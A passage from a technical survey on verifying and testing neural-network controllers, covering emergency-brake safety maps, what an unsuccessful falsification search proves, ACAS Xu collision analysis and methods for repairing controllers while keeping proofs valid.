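*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes the unsettled questions as a benchmark for verifiers, called LinearizeNN. The questions were difficult in 2024 partly because the tools did not accept conditions linking a network's inputs to its outputs. The competition's new specification language, released in 2026, should make such conditions easier to state.

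### A complete map for an emergency brake

Cai and colleagues applied the generator approach to a second problem, a car that must stop before it reaches a stationary vehicle. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. A GAN produced greyscale images from the distance and four latent variables. The controller updated 20 times a second.

They first ran 5,000 random runs from each cell and found failures in 3,463 cells. They then tried to prove the other cells safe one control step at a time, but could not do so for any of them, even those in which the car is almost stationary and nearly 60 metres from the obstacle. A car moving at up to 0.3 metres per second covers at most 1.5 centimetres between updates, but the cells are 60 centimetres long, and the method counts a whole cell as reachable if any part of the computed set crosses into it.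 The computed set can therefore advance a full cell at every step until it reaches the obstacle.

Cai and colleagues reduced this error by joining several control steps into one large network and rounding only at the end. They proved 384 cells with two steps and 2,669 with three. Longer chains required too much computation, and 3,868 cells remained unknown. On the taxiing system, the final region near the centreline covered 661 cells with the earlier method. They reduced this to 383 by analysing the plane's motion and the network together, and to 240 by also joining two steps.

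The latent variables also add to the error. They have no physical meaning, so it is unclear how wide their ranges should be, and the verifier has to allow for every value at every step. Geng and colleagues removed them, so their generator makes exactly one picture for each state. In their tests on four systems, a GAN with latent variables gave bounds on the robustness value 1.9 to 69 times as wide as those from their generator. They also trained the generator to make the controller respond as it would to the real picture, which matters more for the proof than a close visual match. However, with only one picture per state, the proof can't cover changes in lighting or weather.

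In a more recent study, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) keep the variation but give it a physical meaning. They built a colour generator for the braking problem whose only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees, so a proof with this generator covers conditions that an engineer can name. The proof also allows the sun to change height at every step, which makes it more conservative than necessary.

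Their procedure tries falsification first. It samples thousands of runs per cell and recalculates any failing runs at higher precision. If a remaining cell's enclosure is still too large after splitting, the procedure also works backwards from the collision, enclosing all the states that could lead to it, and checks that the forward and backward sets do not overlap. The table compares the results with the 2024 map. A GPU-hour is one hour of computing on one graphics processor.

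| Study and generator | Proved cells | Falsified cells | Unknown cells | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, grey GAN | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| 2026, same grey GAN | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| 2026, colour generator with sun height | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Every cell in the grey map is now either proved or falsified. Working backwards settled more than half of the proved cells (3,774 of 6,536). The complete map also shows that the 2024 search, which used 5,000 random runs per cell, found a failure in all but one of the cells that contain any.

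The complete map is for the less realistic generator, the grey GAN. Its structural similarity to simulated camera frames is 0.449, compared with 0.823 for the colour generator, where 1 means identical pictures. Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unknown cells in the colour map, and they estimate that finishing it would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. Both generators imitate a simulated camera, and no theorem limits how far their pictures may differ from real ones. A smaller caveat is that the software that computes the bounds for the proofs doesn't guard against its own rounding errors.

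The colour map also uses a simpler network than the original benchmark to estimate the distance. The original network relies on attention, which weighs different parts of a picture against one another, and verifiers can bound it only loosely. With 10 GPU-hours for each network, Akinwande and colleagues proved 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. The simpler network was less accurate, with an average error of 38 centimetres compared with 17 for the attention network.

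## What the absence of a counterexample proves

For the camera-based emergency brake, the proofs by Akinwande and colleagues showed that the earlier random search had missed only one of the cells that contain a failure. Before the proofs, nobody could know how many such cells the search had missed, or which ones.

The argument from an unsuccessful search to safety has two premises:

1. The search tried many starting states and found no failing run.
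2. If there were a failing state, the search would almost certainly have found it.

The conclusion is that there is almost certainly no failing state. Anyone can check the first premise against the log of runs. The second is about states that nobody has simulated, so it needs other support.

### A fault that the search misses

Suppose training left a fault in the braking network. If the car starts between 55 and 55.1 metres from the wall at 18 to 18.1 metres per second, the network brakes at only 1 m/s². The car would cover at least 64 metres within the 4-second horizon, so it hits the wall. These starts make up 1/60,000 of the initial set.

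Ten thousand uniform random runs all miss the fault with probability (1 − 1/60,000)^10,000, or about 85%. It takes about 180,000 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one hit. An engineer who gave this fault a 50% chance of existing before the search should still give it a 46% chance if all 10,000 runs miss.

Following the slope of the robustness value doesn't help a search find the fault. Just outside the fault, the car stops about 22.6 metres short of the wall, and the robustness value doesn't indicate that a crash is a few centimetres away. The slope points towards shorter distances and higher speeds, so a search in the cell [50, 60] × [15, 20] ends at the corner (50, 20) with a value of 10.

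The verifier proved this cell safe when the network had no fault, but now it has to allow for braking at 1 m/s² somewhere in the cell, and it returns "unknown". Two of the map's 12 cells are therefore unknown. Every start in [40, 50] × [15, 20] is safe, and only the verifier's overestimate prevents a proof. In [50, 60] × [15, 20], some starts lead to a crash. The search finds no failure in either cell, and its results look better for the faulty one, where the lowest value it finds is 10, compared with 0 in the safe cell.

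### The 3/N bound

If the runs are independent random draws, an engineer can work out how much an unsuccessful search shows. Let p be the probability that a random run fails. Then N independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^N. The largest p that still gives this result a 5% chance satisfies

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After N runs without a failure, the engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/N.

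The rule is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of clean runs needed to bound the failure rate: 29 for a rate below 0.10, 299 for 0.01 and 2,995 for 0.001.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses Hoeffding's inequality for the same situation, replacing (1 − p)^N with 2e^(−2Np²). With that formula, an engineer would need about 1.8 million clean runs instead of 2,995 to bound the failure rate below 0.001.

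For the faulty braking car, 10,000 clean runs give an upper bound of 0.0003 on the failure probability. This bound applies only to the unfalsified part of the initial set, because random runs over the whole rectangle would soon hit the known crashes near the wall. The bound is correct, since the fault adds only about 0.000017 to the failure probability, but a bound on how often failures occur can't rule them out, and this car still crashes from some starts.

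The runs must also come from the distribution that the system meets in operation. If drivers often approach this wall from 55 metres at 18 metres per second, the fault causes far more crashes than you would expect from its area. Strict requirements take an impractical number of runs. Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take about 3 billion simulated hours without a failure.

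### Why an optimiser's runs don't count

The 3/N bound does not apply to a falsifier that uses earlier results to choose the next candidate, because its runs are not independent and don't follow the operating distribution.

Suppose the network had a much larger fault and didn't brake at all from distances above 58 metres. The car would crash from 20% of the cell [50, 60] × [15, 20]. A search that starts in the middle of the cell and follows the slope would move away from these states, so it could make 1,000 runs without finding a crash. With N = 1,000, the formula would give a bound of 0.3%, far below the true 20%.

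Pedrielli and colleagues point out that falsifiers are fast because they sample selectively, which also makes an unsuccessful search hard to interpret. Böhme and Paul go further in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, arguing that a search for a single failing input gives no confidence when it finds none. Their claim is too strong for searches that use independent random draws, but it is a fair warning about optimisers.

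Fuzzing tests software with large numbers of generated inputs. Many fuzzers keep inputs that trigger new behaviour and mutate them, so the sampling changes as the test proceeds. *STADS* (2018) found that this adaptive bias strongly affects estimates of the remaining risk early in a test and fades as discoveries slow down. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), later work showed that existing methods significantly underestimate the risk of undiscovered bugs.

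Weighting the runs can correct for a known bias. In importance sampling, which Corso and colleagues describe, the engineer draws runs from a distribution q that favours failures and weights each failure by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the density of that run in operation. This works only if q assigns some probability to every failing run. Nelder–Mead doesn't meet this condition, because it computes its next candidate from the last few and every other candidate has zero probability. If no run fails, the estimated failure probability is zero whatever the weights are.

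*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the true chance of an unseen failure. With high probability, the bound holds throughout the test, so the tester can use the results to decide when to stop. The tester can also choose tests adaptively, provided they know how the test distribution differs from the deployment distribution.

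A simpler solution is to reserve part of the budget for independent random runs and count only those. In the falsification competition, for example, a tool with 1,500 simulations could spend 1,000 on guided search and 500 on random runs. If it found no failure, the random runs would support a bound of 0.6%.

### A limit on how fast the result can change

A single run can prove a whole region safe if there is a known limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how quickly the robustness value changes between neighbouring starts. If the value changes by at most K per unit of distance and a run has value r, every start closer than r/K to that run's start is safe too.

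Without the fault, the braking car's value changes by at most 1 for each metre of distance and at most 4 for each metre per second of speed. The run from (55, 17.5), the centre of the cell [50, 60] × [15, 20], has a value of 24.4. No point in the cell differs from the centre by more than 5 metres and 2.5 metres per second, so the value is at least 24.4 − (5 + 4 × 2.5) = 9.4 throughout the cell. One simulation and the two constants are therefore enough to prove the entire cell safe.

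This proof fails because the value drops from about 22.6 to −9 at the fault's edge. A standard ReLU network's output is continuous, but it can change very steeply. If the drop happened over one centimetre, the constant would be at least 3,160 per metre, and a run with a value of 22.6 would prove safety for only about 7 millimetres around it. Covering the cell at that spacing would take roughly half a million runs, some of which would hit the fault.

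Zhang, Ruan and Xu, in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, build a verifier called DeepNNC on this idea. They prove that a closed loop has a Lipschitz constant whenever its plant and network do. Over one control period of length T, the distance between two runs grows by at most a factor of

(1 + LᵤLₙT) × e^(LₓT),

where Lₙ is the network's constant and Lᵤ and Lₓ are the plant's constants for the command and the state. The factors multiply from one period to the next, so even a factor of 1.1 exceeds 13,000 after 100 periods.

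DeepNNC does not compute the constant from this formula. It estimates it from the runs, by taking the steepest slope between neighbouring samples and multiplying it by a safety factor r greater than 1. It then finds a lower bound on an output of the system as follows:

1. Simulate both ends of an interval of starts.
2. Compute the lowest value the output could reach between them if the estimated constant is correct. For end values a and b, constant L and width w, this is (a + b)/2 − Lw/2.
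3. Take the interval with the lowest such bound and simulate the start where that low point would lie.
4. Stop when the lowest bound is close enough to the lowest simulated value.

For the braking car at 18 metres per second, runs starting at 50 and 60 metres give values of 17.6 and 27.6. The slope between them is 1, so with r = 1.5 the estimated constant is 1.5 and the first lower bound is 22.6 − 7.5 = 15.1. With a tolerance of 0.1 metres, the search stops after five runs, which start at 50, 50.3, 51.7, 53.1 and 60 metres. It returns a lower bound of about 17.5 metres for the whole interval, although the car crashes when it starts at 55 metres.

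Zhang and colleagues prove that DeepNNC's bounds are sound even if it stops early, provided the constant is large enough. They estimate the constant from samples, and the estimate is guaranteed to be large enough only as the number of samples approaches infinity. DeepNNC was on average 56 times faster than Verisig 2.0, a verifier based on Taylor models, and produced tighter sets. Zhang and colleagues checked that the sets were large enough by comparing them with 1,000 simulated states on a grid. This test could miss the same narrow faults as the estimate.

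A constant with its own proof avoids this problem. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) bounds the network's constant with a convex program, an optimisation problem with no misleading local minima. It uses the bound to enclose the reachable set and splits the set where the enclosure is too loose, so it is a verifier in its own right. *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* (2020) lists three practical obstacles: precise constants are rarely available for systems learned from data, tight bounds for networks take a lot of computation, and the resulting sets are often too conservative.

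### Filling the space evenly

Corso and colleagues ask, "when is testing complete?" Coverage measures are meant to answer this by scoring how well the runs fill the search space. The coverage of a map, by contrast, counts only proved cells.

One measure is dispersion, the radius of the largest ball that contains no sampled start. Dispersion is hard to compute in many dimensions, so a common substitute is the average distance from each point of a grid over the space to the nearest run. The score based on this average reaches 100% when every grid point has a run.

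For the braking car, 10,000 runs could form a grid of 100 distances and 100 speeds, with one run at the centre of each box. Coverage on that grid is 100%. Two of the runs start 55 metres from the wall, at 17.975 and 18.125 metres per second. The fault lies between those two speeds, and the car stops safely in both runs.

A finer grid with a spacing of 0.1 in both variables takes 60,000 runs and can't miss a fault of this size, while random sampling takes three times as many runs for a 95% chance of finding it. But the engineer would have to know the size of the fault in advance to choose the spacing, and a fault half as wide and half as high would require four times as many grid runs.

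Another measure, star discrepancy, compares each region's share of the runs with its share of the volume and takes the largest difference. For a region with no runs, the difference equals its share of the volume, so leaving the fault untested can account for a discrepancy of no more than 1/60,000.

*Coverage Explorer* (2023) argues that coverage-guided testing avoids the local minima that trap falsifiers because it explores the entire state space. It does avoid them, but it can still miss failures between the samples. To prove safety, the engineer must combine the dispersion of the samples, h, with a Lipschitz constant, K. If every possible start lies within h of a tested start, and every run has a value greater than K × h, then every start is safe.

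### Guarantees in the limit

Many search methods are proven to find the lowest value as the number of runs goes to infinity. Even uniform random sampling has this property, but it has an 85% chance of missing the braking fault after 10,000 runs. That chance falls to 19% after 100,000 runs and to less than one in 10 million after a million.

An engineer can't use the theorem to decide when to stop, because the rate depends on the size of the fault. If the fault had one-hundredth of the area, a million runs would still miss it 85% of the time. Part-X's error theorem applies after a finite number of runs, but it depends on assumptions about the system that the runs cannot confirm.

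### Does testing every cell help?

Dividing the initial set into cells and testing each one is called partition testing in software engineering. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, compared it with random testing and found little difference between the two, even though partition testing seems more thorough.

If a program fails on a share θ of its inputs, n random tests find at least one failure with probability

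1 − (1 − θ)^n.

If the tester instead makes nᵢ tests in subdomain i, where the failure rate is θᵢ, the probability is

1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … .

In Hamlet and Taylor's simplest model, an input in use is equally likely to fall in any subdomain, and each subdomain gets one test. Partition testing has its greatest advantage when the failures exactly fill one subdomain. In that case, with a failure rate of 1% and 100 subdomains, partition testing is certain to find a failure, while 100 random tests find one 63% of the time. In more realistic versions of the model, where some subdomains had high failure rates and others low ones, random testing was usually at least 80% as effective as partition testing, and a modest number of extra random tests made up the difference.

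In the braking map, the hidden fault fills 1/5,000 of its cell. One random run in each of the 12 cells has a 1/5,000 chance of hitting it, and 12 random runs over the whole rectangle have almost exactly the same chance. Dividing the runs among the cells makes almost no difference because the cells are much larger than the fault.

Hamlet and Taylor found that partition testing did clearly better than random testing only when it directed more tests to places where failures were likely. Contrary to their expectation, it mattered little whether all the inputs in a subdomain behaved alike. They therefore suggest concentrating tests on suspicious code, such as routines written by the least experienced programmer or those with a history of failure.

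Tests designed to find failures can't show how reliable a program is in normal use. To be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about 4.6 million successful random tests from normal operation. One successful test in each of 100 subdomains supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25, however cleverly the tester chose the subdomains.

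Systematic testing can also take too long for what it adds. Böhme and Paul consider an ideal method that never tests two inputs from the same group of equivalent inputs. They compare it with random testing that takes 10 milliseconds per test, with the goal of covering 90% of the inputs. Even the ideal method is slower on average if each of its tests takes more than 41 milliseconds.

### What proof adds to an unsuccessful search

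Failures can't occur in cells that a verifier has proved safe, so the engineer can draw every random run from the unproved cells. The 3/N bound then applies to those cells alone.

If 3,000 independent random runs of the braking car without the hidden fault produce no failures, the failure rate in the sampled region is at most about 0.001, with 95% confidence. Multiplying this bound by the probability of starting in the region gives the most that the region can contribute to the overall failure probability. The table assumes that all starts in the rectangle are equally likely.

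| Region that receives the 3,000 runs | Share of the initial set | Most it can add to the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| All nine unfalsified cells | 75% | 0.00075 |
| The one unknown cell | 8.3% | 0.00008 |
| The part still unknown after splitting that cell | 2.1% | 0.00002 |

The proofs improve the bound by a factor of 36 with the same number of runs. Without them, the engineer would need 108,000 runs over the nine cells to get the same bound. In both cases, the three falsified cells add a much larger share of crashes.

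The engineer must draw these runs after fixing the region. The original search labelled these cells unfalsified because its runs there succeeded, so reusing those runs as evidence would be circular.

Calculating one bound for the combined region also gives a tighter result than adding up separate bounds. If 3,000 runs are divided evenly among the nine cells, each cell has only 333 runs and a bound of about 0.009. The nine contributions then add up to 0.0068, compared with 0.00075 for the combined region. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds compounds their pessimism.

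However small the bound on the failure probability gets, it remains a statistical claim. If 3,000 random runs in each of the two unknown cells found no failure, both cells would get the same bound, even though one contains the hidden fault. There is a 55% chance that all 3,000 runs in the faulty cell would miss it.

Splitting can do more to find the fault. Suppose the verifier bounds the network's commands tightly enough to prove safe every box that doesn't touch the fault. If it halves the faulty cell in both directions and does the same to every box that stays unknown, five rounds take 36 proof attempts and leave two boxes. Each is about 0.31 metres by 0.16 metres per second, and they meet at a distance of 55 metres. The fault fills a fifth of one box and touches the edge of the other. Twenty random runs in each box would then find a crash with probability 99%, whereas uniform sampling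 needs 180,000 runs for 95%.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) also combines sampling with reasoning about whole regions of inputs. It points out that a counterexample shows only that a program can fail, while a reliability requirement limits how often it may fail. Its estimators combine each region's probability, a confidence bound on the region's failure rate, and a symbolic rule for closing regions.

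*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for the probability that a network's output is safe. The method uses samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, then encloses regions on each side. The same idea works for the braking map without the hidden fault. With further splitting, the verifier proved 81.3% of the rectangle safe, and a separate lower bound on the stopping distance showed that another 2.1% contains only unsafe starts. If all starts are equally likely, the probability of a safe stop is therefore between 81.3% and 97.9%. These limits are certain for the model, so they need no confidence level.

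### Working backwards from a collision

ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows how much random simulation can miss. Clavière and colleagues had proved 90.3% of their encounters safe but had not determined whether the rest contained collisions. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran tried to prove the networks safe for all the speeds and directions in their operating range, but found collisions.

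Their method changes the controller slightly. Before a network reads the state, a rounding step replaces the positions, speeds and heading with values from a fixed grid. This is called quantisation. The network then sees only a finite number of different inputs, so a tool can run it on each one and doesn't have to bound its output over a continuous set. The analysis works backwards:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small sets of states.
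2. For each set and each possible command, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. This is possible because the plant is linear while the command stays fixed.
3. Keep only those earlier states from which the network, given the rounded input, really issues that command.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

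If every set runs out of earlier states, the system with rounding is safe. If a path leads back to a permitted starting state, Bak and Tran replay that encounter with the original networks and no rounding. A collision in the replay is a real counterexample for the original model. If the aircraft miss each other, Bak and Tran make the grid finer and try again.

Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually either finds a collision in the original system or proves the rounded system safe. The proof of safety doesn't carry over to the original networks. Suppose a rounding step gave the braking network the centre of a box spanning one metre and one metre per second. From every start in the hidden fault, the network would receive 55.5 metres and 18.5 metres per second and brake normally. The rounded system would be safe there, but the original would still crash. Keeping the rounding step in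 the deployed controller would solve this, and they suggest that it could be attractive for certification.

The model makes the controller's task easier than it would be in real flight. The other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the controlled aircraft follows each advisory exactly and at once. Bak and Tran check for collisions only once a second, so the safety proofs don't rule out a collision between checks. The counterexamples are still valid, because each one shows a collision at the moment of a check.

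A coarse grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees gave about 1.27 million sets to check. The analysis usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the aircraft also collided in replays with the original networks. In one case, the controlled aircraft was already moving away from the other's path when the system turned it back into the collision. In another, which lasted 159 seconds, the command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before impact, as the angle to the other aircraft passed from −180 to 180 degrees. The direction had hardly changed, but the network's input had jumped, which Bak and Tran consider a likely cause.

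Many collisions involved a slow controlled aircraft and a fast intruder. Bak and Tran therefore limited the controlled aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and halved the grid spacing for position and speed. The analysis then proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes. The proof failed for speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and after refining the grid, they found a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second.

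To see what simulation alone would have found, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters for each of two situations. In one, both aircraft stay at the same altitude. In the other, the aircraft start at different altitudes and reach the same one later.

| | Same altitude | Different altitudes at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per batch of 1.5 million runs | 17.07 | 0.07 |
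| Highest speed of the controlled aircraft in any simulated collision (feet per second) | 452.3 | 343.0 |
| Speed in a collision found by working backwards (feet per second) | 881.6 | 964.1 |

When the aircraft start at different altitudes, about one random run in 21 million ends in a collision, so roughly 93% of batches would contain no collisions. A batch without collisions would correctly bound the failure rate at 2 in a million, even though the system can steer one aircraft into another.

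The simulations were also misleading about where collisions can happen. After 150 million runs for each situation, an engineer might have concluded that collisions happen only when the controlled aircraft flies below about 450 feet per second. Bak and Tran compared their method with only one testing method, uniform random simulation, so it is unknown whether a falsifier guided by the distance between the aircraft would have found the collisions at higher speeds.

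## Repairing the controller and keeping the map valid

Once someone has found a collision, engineers usually want to change the controller. A safety proof applies to only one network, so after a change every proved cell becomes unknown until a verifier checks it again. A network produces all its commands from the same weights, so changing them to fix one crash can alter the commands for states far from it.

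Suppose an engineer retrains the braking network on the three crashes from the map, which start at (20, 15), (20, 20) and (30, 20), with a target braking rate of 10 m/s². The new network brakes at 10 m/s² near the wall, and the car stops in time from all three starts. But the training has also lowered the braking rate from 5 to 3 m/s² at distances of 50 metres or more. The verifier had proved the cell at (50, 20) safe for the old network, but from there the car now travels 56 metres within the 4-second horizon and hits the wall.

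The old counterexamples still serve as tests, and each takes one simulation to run. If the new network fails from the same starting state and a validated run confirms the failure, the cell stays falsified. If the new network succeeds, the cell becomes unknown. Passing these tests is weak evidence, because the engineer trained the new network to pass them. To bound the failure rate, the engineer needs fresh random runs of the new network.

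### How many proofs a repair can break

Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) measured this on two systems in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*. An underwater vehicle must stay within a range of distances from a pipe for 30 seconds, and a car must climb out of a valley within 110 seconds. They divided the vehicle's initial set into 2,000 regions and the car's into 900, tried to prove that the controller meets its requirement from each region, and simulated 100 runs from each.

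ISAR repairs a failing region by making random changes to the network's weights and mostly keeping those that raise the robustness values there. It also rejects any change that makes a sampled run from a proved region fail. The table compares ISAR with a version without this protection.

| System and repair | Proved | Unknown | Falsified | Proofs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, before repair | 141 | 963 | 896 | – |
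| Underwater vehicle, no protection | 132 | 1,702 | 166 | 9 |
| Underwater vehicle, ISAR | 173 | 1,661 | 166 | 0 |
| Mountain car, before repair | 366 | 11 | 523 | – |
| Mountain car, no protection | 485 | 52 | 363 | 29 |
| Mountain car, ISAR | 469 | 21 | 410 | 0 |

On the underwater vehicle, both versions removed all sampled failures from 730 regions. Most of those regions became unknown, not proved. The number of falsified regions fell by exactly 730, so the nine regions that lost their proofs also became unknown rather than falsified.

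The unprotected repair did more damage on the mountain car. It fixed 189 regions, but the number of falsified regions fell by only 160, so 29 others must have gained a failure. Only 11 regions were unknown beforehand, so at least 18 of the 29 had been proved safe. ISAR fixed 123 regions, and the number of falsified regions fell by 113. It lost no proofs, so the ten new failures must be in regions that had been unknown, which ISAR does not protect. A repair that preserves every proof can therefore still make a safe but unproved region unsafe.

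ISAR's protection is based on samples, so Lu and colleagues ran the verifier on every region again at the end. At their average times per region, one full pass takes about 130 hours of processor time for the underwater vehicle and 490 for the mountain car. In *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (2025), Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues later compared ISAR with reinforcement learning, imitation of a safe controller, and a shield that intervenes during operation, and found that only ISAR preserved all the verified regions.

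### Reusing parts of an old proof

Engineers can prepare for later changes by proving more than the current controller needs. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes a method that replaces each weight with an interval and encloses the outputs of every network whose weights lie in those intervals. The result remains valid after an update as long as the new weights stay within the intervals. Wider intervals allow larger updates but make the enclosure looser.

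The same idea works with commands. In the braking cell [50, 60] × [15, 20], the verifier could allow any braking rate of at least 4.5 m/s². The car then needs at most 44.4 metres to stop, or 48.9 with the verifier's 10% margin, still less than 50. A retrained network that brakes at 4.8 m/s² throughout the cell would keep the proof valid, but the one that brakes at 3 m/s² would not.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) presents a verifier that reuses the case splits from an old proof. It still has to verify the new network, but it doesn't have to search from scratch for useful splits.

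### Training on counterexamples

In counterexample-guided training, a falsifier supplies the training data. *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles* (Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) uses this method to train small networks that steer a simulated car or quadrotor along a path. The vehicle must stay within a fixed distance of the path, obey velocity limits and reach a target area.

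The network learns from a model-predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem at each control step. This teacher is reliable but slow. The training loop works as follows:

1. Train a network to imitate the teacher's commands on a small set of states.
2. Search for runs in which the network violates the requirement.
3. Compute the teacher's commands for the states along each failing run, and keep the states where teacher and network clearly disagree.
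4. Add a fixed number of these examples to all the earlier ones, and train again.

The car's training set started with 200 examples and grew by 100 per round, and the quadrotor's started with 100 and grew by 50. Clavière and colleagues kept the old examples because a network trained only on the latest failures might lose behaviour that was already correct.

Their falsifier follows the gradient, much like that of Yaghoubi and Fainekos. It restarts from a new random state after a set number of moves or as soon as a run fails.

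With 250 runs per search, the slope-following search found failures in 12 of 13 car networks and all 10 quadrotor networks sampled during training. Uniform random search found failures in five of the car networks and none of the quadrotor networks. The slope-following search found no failures in the remaining car network, but random search found two failing runs there and a grid search found one.

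The loop ran until the falsifier found no failure within its budget, up to a limit of 25 rounds. It succeeded on 44 of 50 tasks, 20 for the car and 24 for the quadrotor. Of those, 26 took at most two rounds and only four took more than five.

Clavière and colleagues leave formal verification of the final networks to future work, so "success" means only that the last search found no counterexample. The car network for which 250 slope-following runs found no counterexample shows how the loop could stop with an unsafe controller. On a map, the entire initial set of each final network would be an unfalsified remainder for a verifier to check.

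### When the verifier supplies the counterexamples

If a complete verifier replaces the falsifier, the loop can stop only with a proof. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) trains a controller together with a certificate, a second function that must meet conditions on single steps. If those conditions hold, whole runs are safe. The verifier Marabou looks for violations, and training then adds points near each one to avoid fitting the network to an isolated state.

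But such a loop may never stop. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) proved that it terminates for linear models and single ReLU neurons, but can run forever for ReLU networks if the input set is unbounded. They left the question open for bounded input sets, the usual case in practice. Their results concern a network's immediate outputs, so they don't cover the extra difficulty of closed-loop control. In their experiments, falsifiers often made repair faster by finding counterexamples before the slower verifier had to run.

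*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes retraining a car controller with more emergency braking by other cars. The early results looked promising, but the verifier then ran for 1.9 hours and returned 11,059 regions with counterexamples.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* points out another drawback of training on counterexamples: the resulting network may be hard to verify even if it behaves well. Certified training addresses this by including the verifier's bounds in the training objective. The method in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025), for instance, penalises large reachable sets, so training favours controllers that the verifier can enclose tightly.

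### Repair from a failed proof

ReachECO, the repair method of Kresse and colleagues, starts from a failed reachability analysis and changes only selected commands. It requires a controller that divides the state space into finitely many boxes, called policy cells, and gives one fixed command in each. The cells of a map, by contrast, divide only the initial set. The verifier can look up the exact command for each policy cell, so it doesn't have to enclose the network's output.

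Suppose the braking car's controller updates once a second and can brake at 0, 5 or 10 m/s². From (34, 20), the car coasts for the first second and reaches (14, 20). Even if it brakes at 10 m/s², it will cover 15 metres in the next second, so it can no longer avoid the wall.

ReachECO represents this problem as an obligation, a box of states and the number of steps for which it must find a safe continuation. The first obligation is to find a command that is safe for one step from (14, 20). None exists, so the algorithm backtracks to the previous state, (34, 20), and looks for a continuation that is safe for two steps. Braking at 5 m/s² works, since the car reaches (16.5, 15) and is still short of the wall a second later whichever command it follows next. Braking at 10 m/s² also works.

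A box of states can spread over several policy cells after one step, and the search must find a safe command for each cell. ReachECO also records boxes from which no available command can prevent a later violation. These boxes form the losing set, which later searches avoid.

The algorithm stores every safe continuation it finds as a constraint. A solver then looks for one command per policy cell that satisfies all the constraints, preferably close to the original commands. Two constraints may conflict, such as when one failure requires a left turn in a policy cell and another requires a right turn there. ReachECO then backtracks further and looks for an earlier way to avoid the failure. If the conflict remains at the initial step, it returns "unknown".

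Kresse and colleagues apply the repair to controllers built as digital circuits that can be trained by gradient descent. A small extra circuit detects the repaired policy cells and adds a stored correction to the command. Everywhere else it adds zero, so the original commands don't change.

### Why a local patch needs a new check

In the example, the solver picks 5 m/s² for the first second because it is closest to the original command. The car arrives at (16.5, 15) instead of (14, 20), in a policy cell that the verifier may never have examined. If the controller coasts there, the car is 1.5 metres from the wall after two seconds, still moving at 15 m/s. It has satisfied the two-step constraint but will crash in the third second.

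ReachECO therefore resumes verification from the earliest step that the change could affect and recomputes all later sets. It does the same when the losing set grows, because a step it had accepted may lead to a state now known to be lost. In the example, the new check finds the crash and starts another repair, which makes the car brake at 10 m/s² in the second step.

Part of a map can still be valid after a local patch. If the computed sets for an initial cell never touch a patched policy cell at a control update, all runs from that initial cell receive the same commands as before, and the old proof remains valid. An old counterexample also remains valid if its run avoids the patched cells. Retraining can change the command in any state, so old results cannot be kept this way.

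### What ReachECO guarantees

Kresse and colleagues prove three results:

- **Soundness.** If ReachECO returns a controller, no run of the model from the initial set enters the unsafe set within the verified horizon. If the reachable sets stop growing, the guarantee has no time limit. The proof assumes sound enclosures, including between control updates, and a new check of every affected step. In tasks with a goal, the guarantee ends when a run reaches it.
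- **Termination.** ReachECO always stops, with either a repaired controller or "unknown". This requires a finite number of policy cells, commands, time steps and initial boxes, and a solver that finds a joint repair whenever one exists.
- **Relative completeness.** Suppose some choice of commands for the existing policy cells is safe according to the tool's own enclosures and its final losing set. If ReachECO searches all available commands, it will then find a safe controller, though not necessarily that one.

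The last result doesn't cover a controller that is safe but can't be proved safe because the enclosures are too loose. Searching every command is also usually too slow. A weaker version of the result applies if the search is restricted to a subset of commands that includes those of some provably safe controller.

### Repairs on three benchmarks

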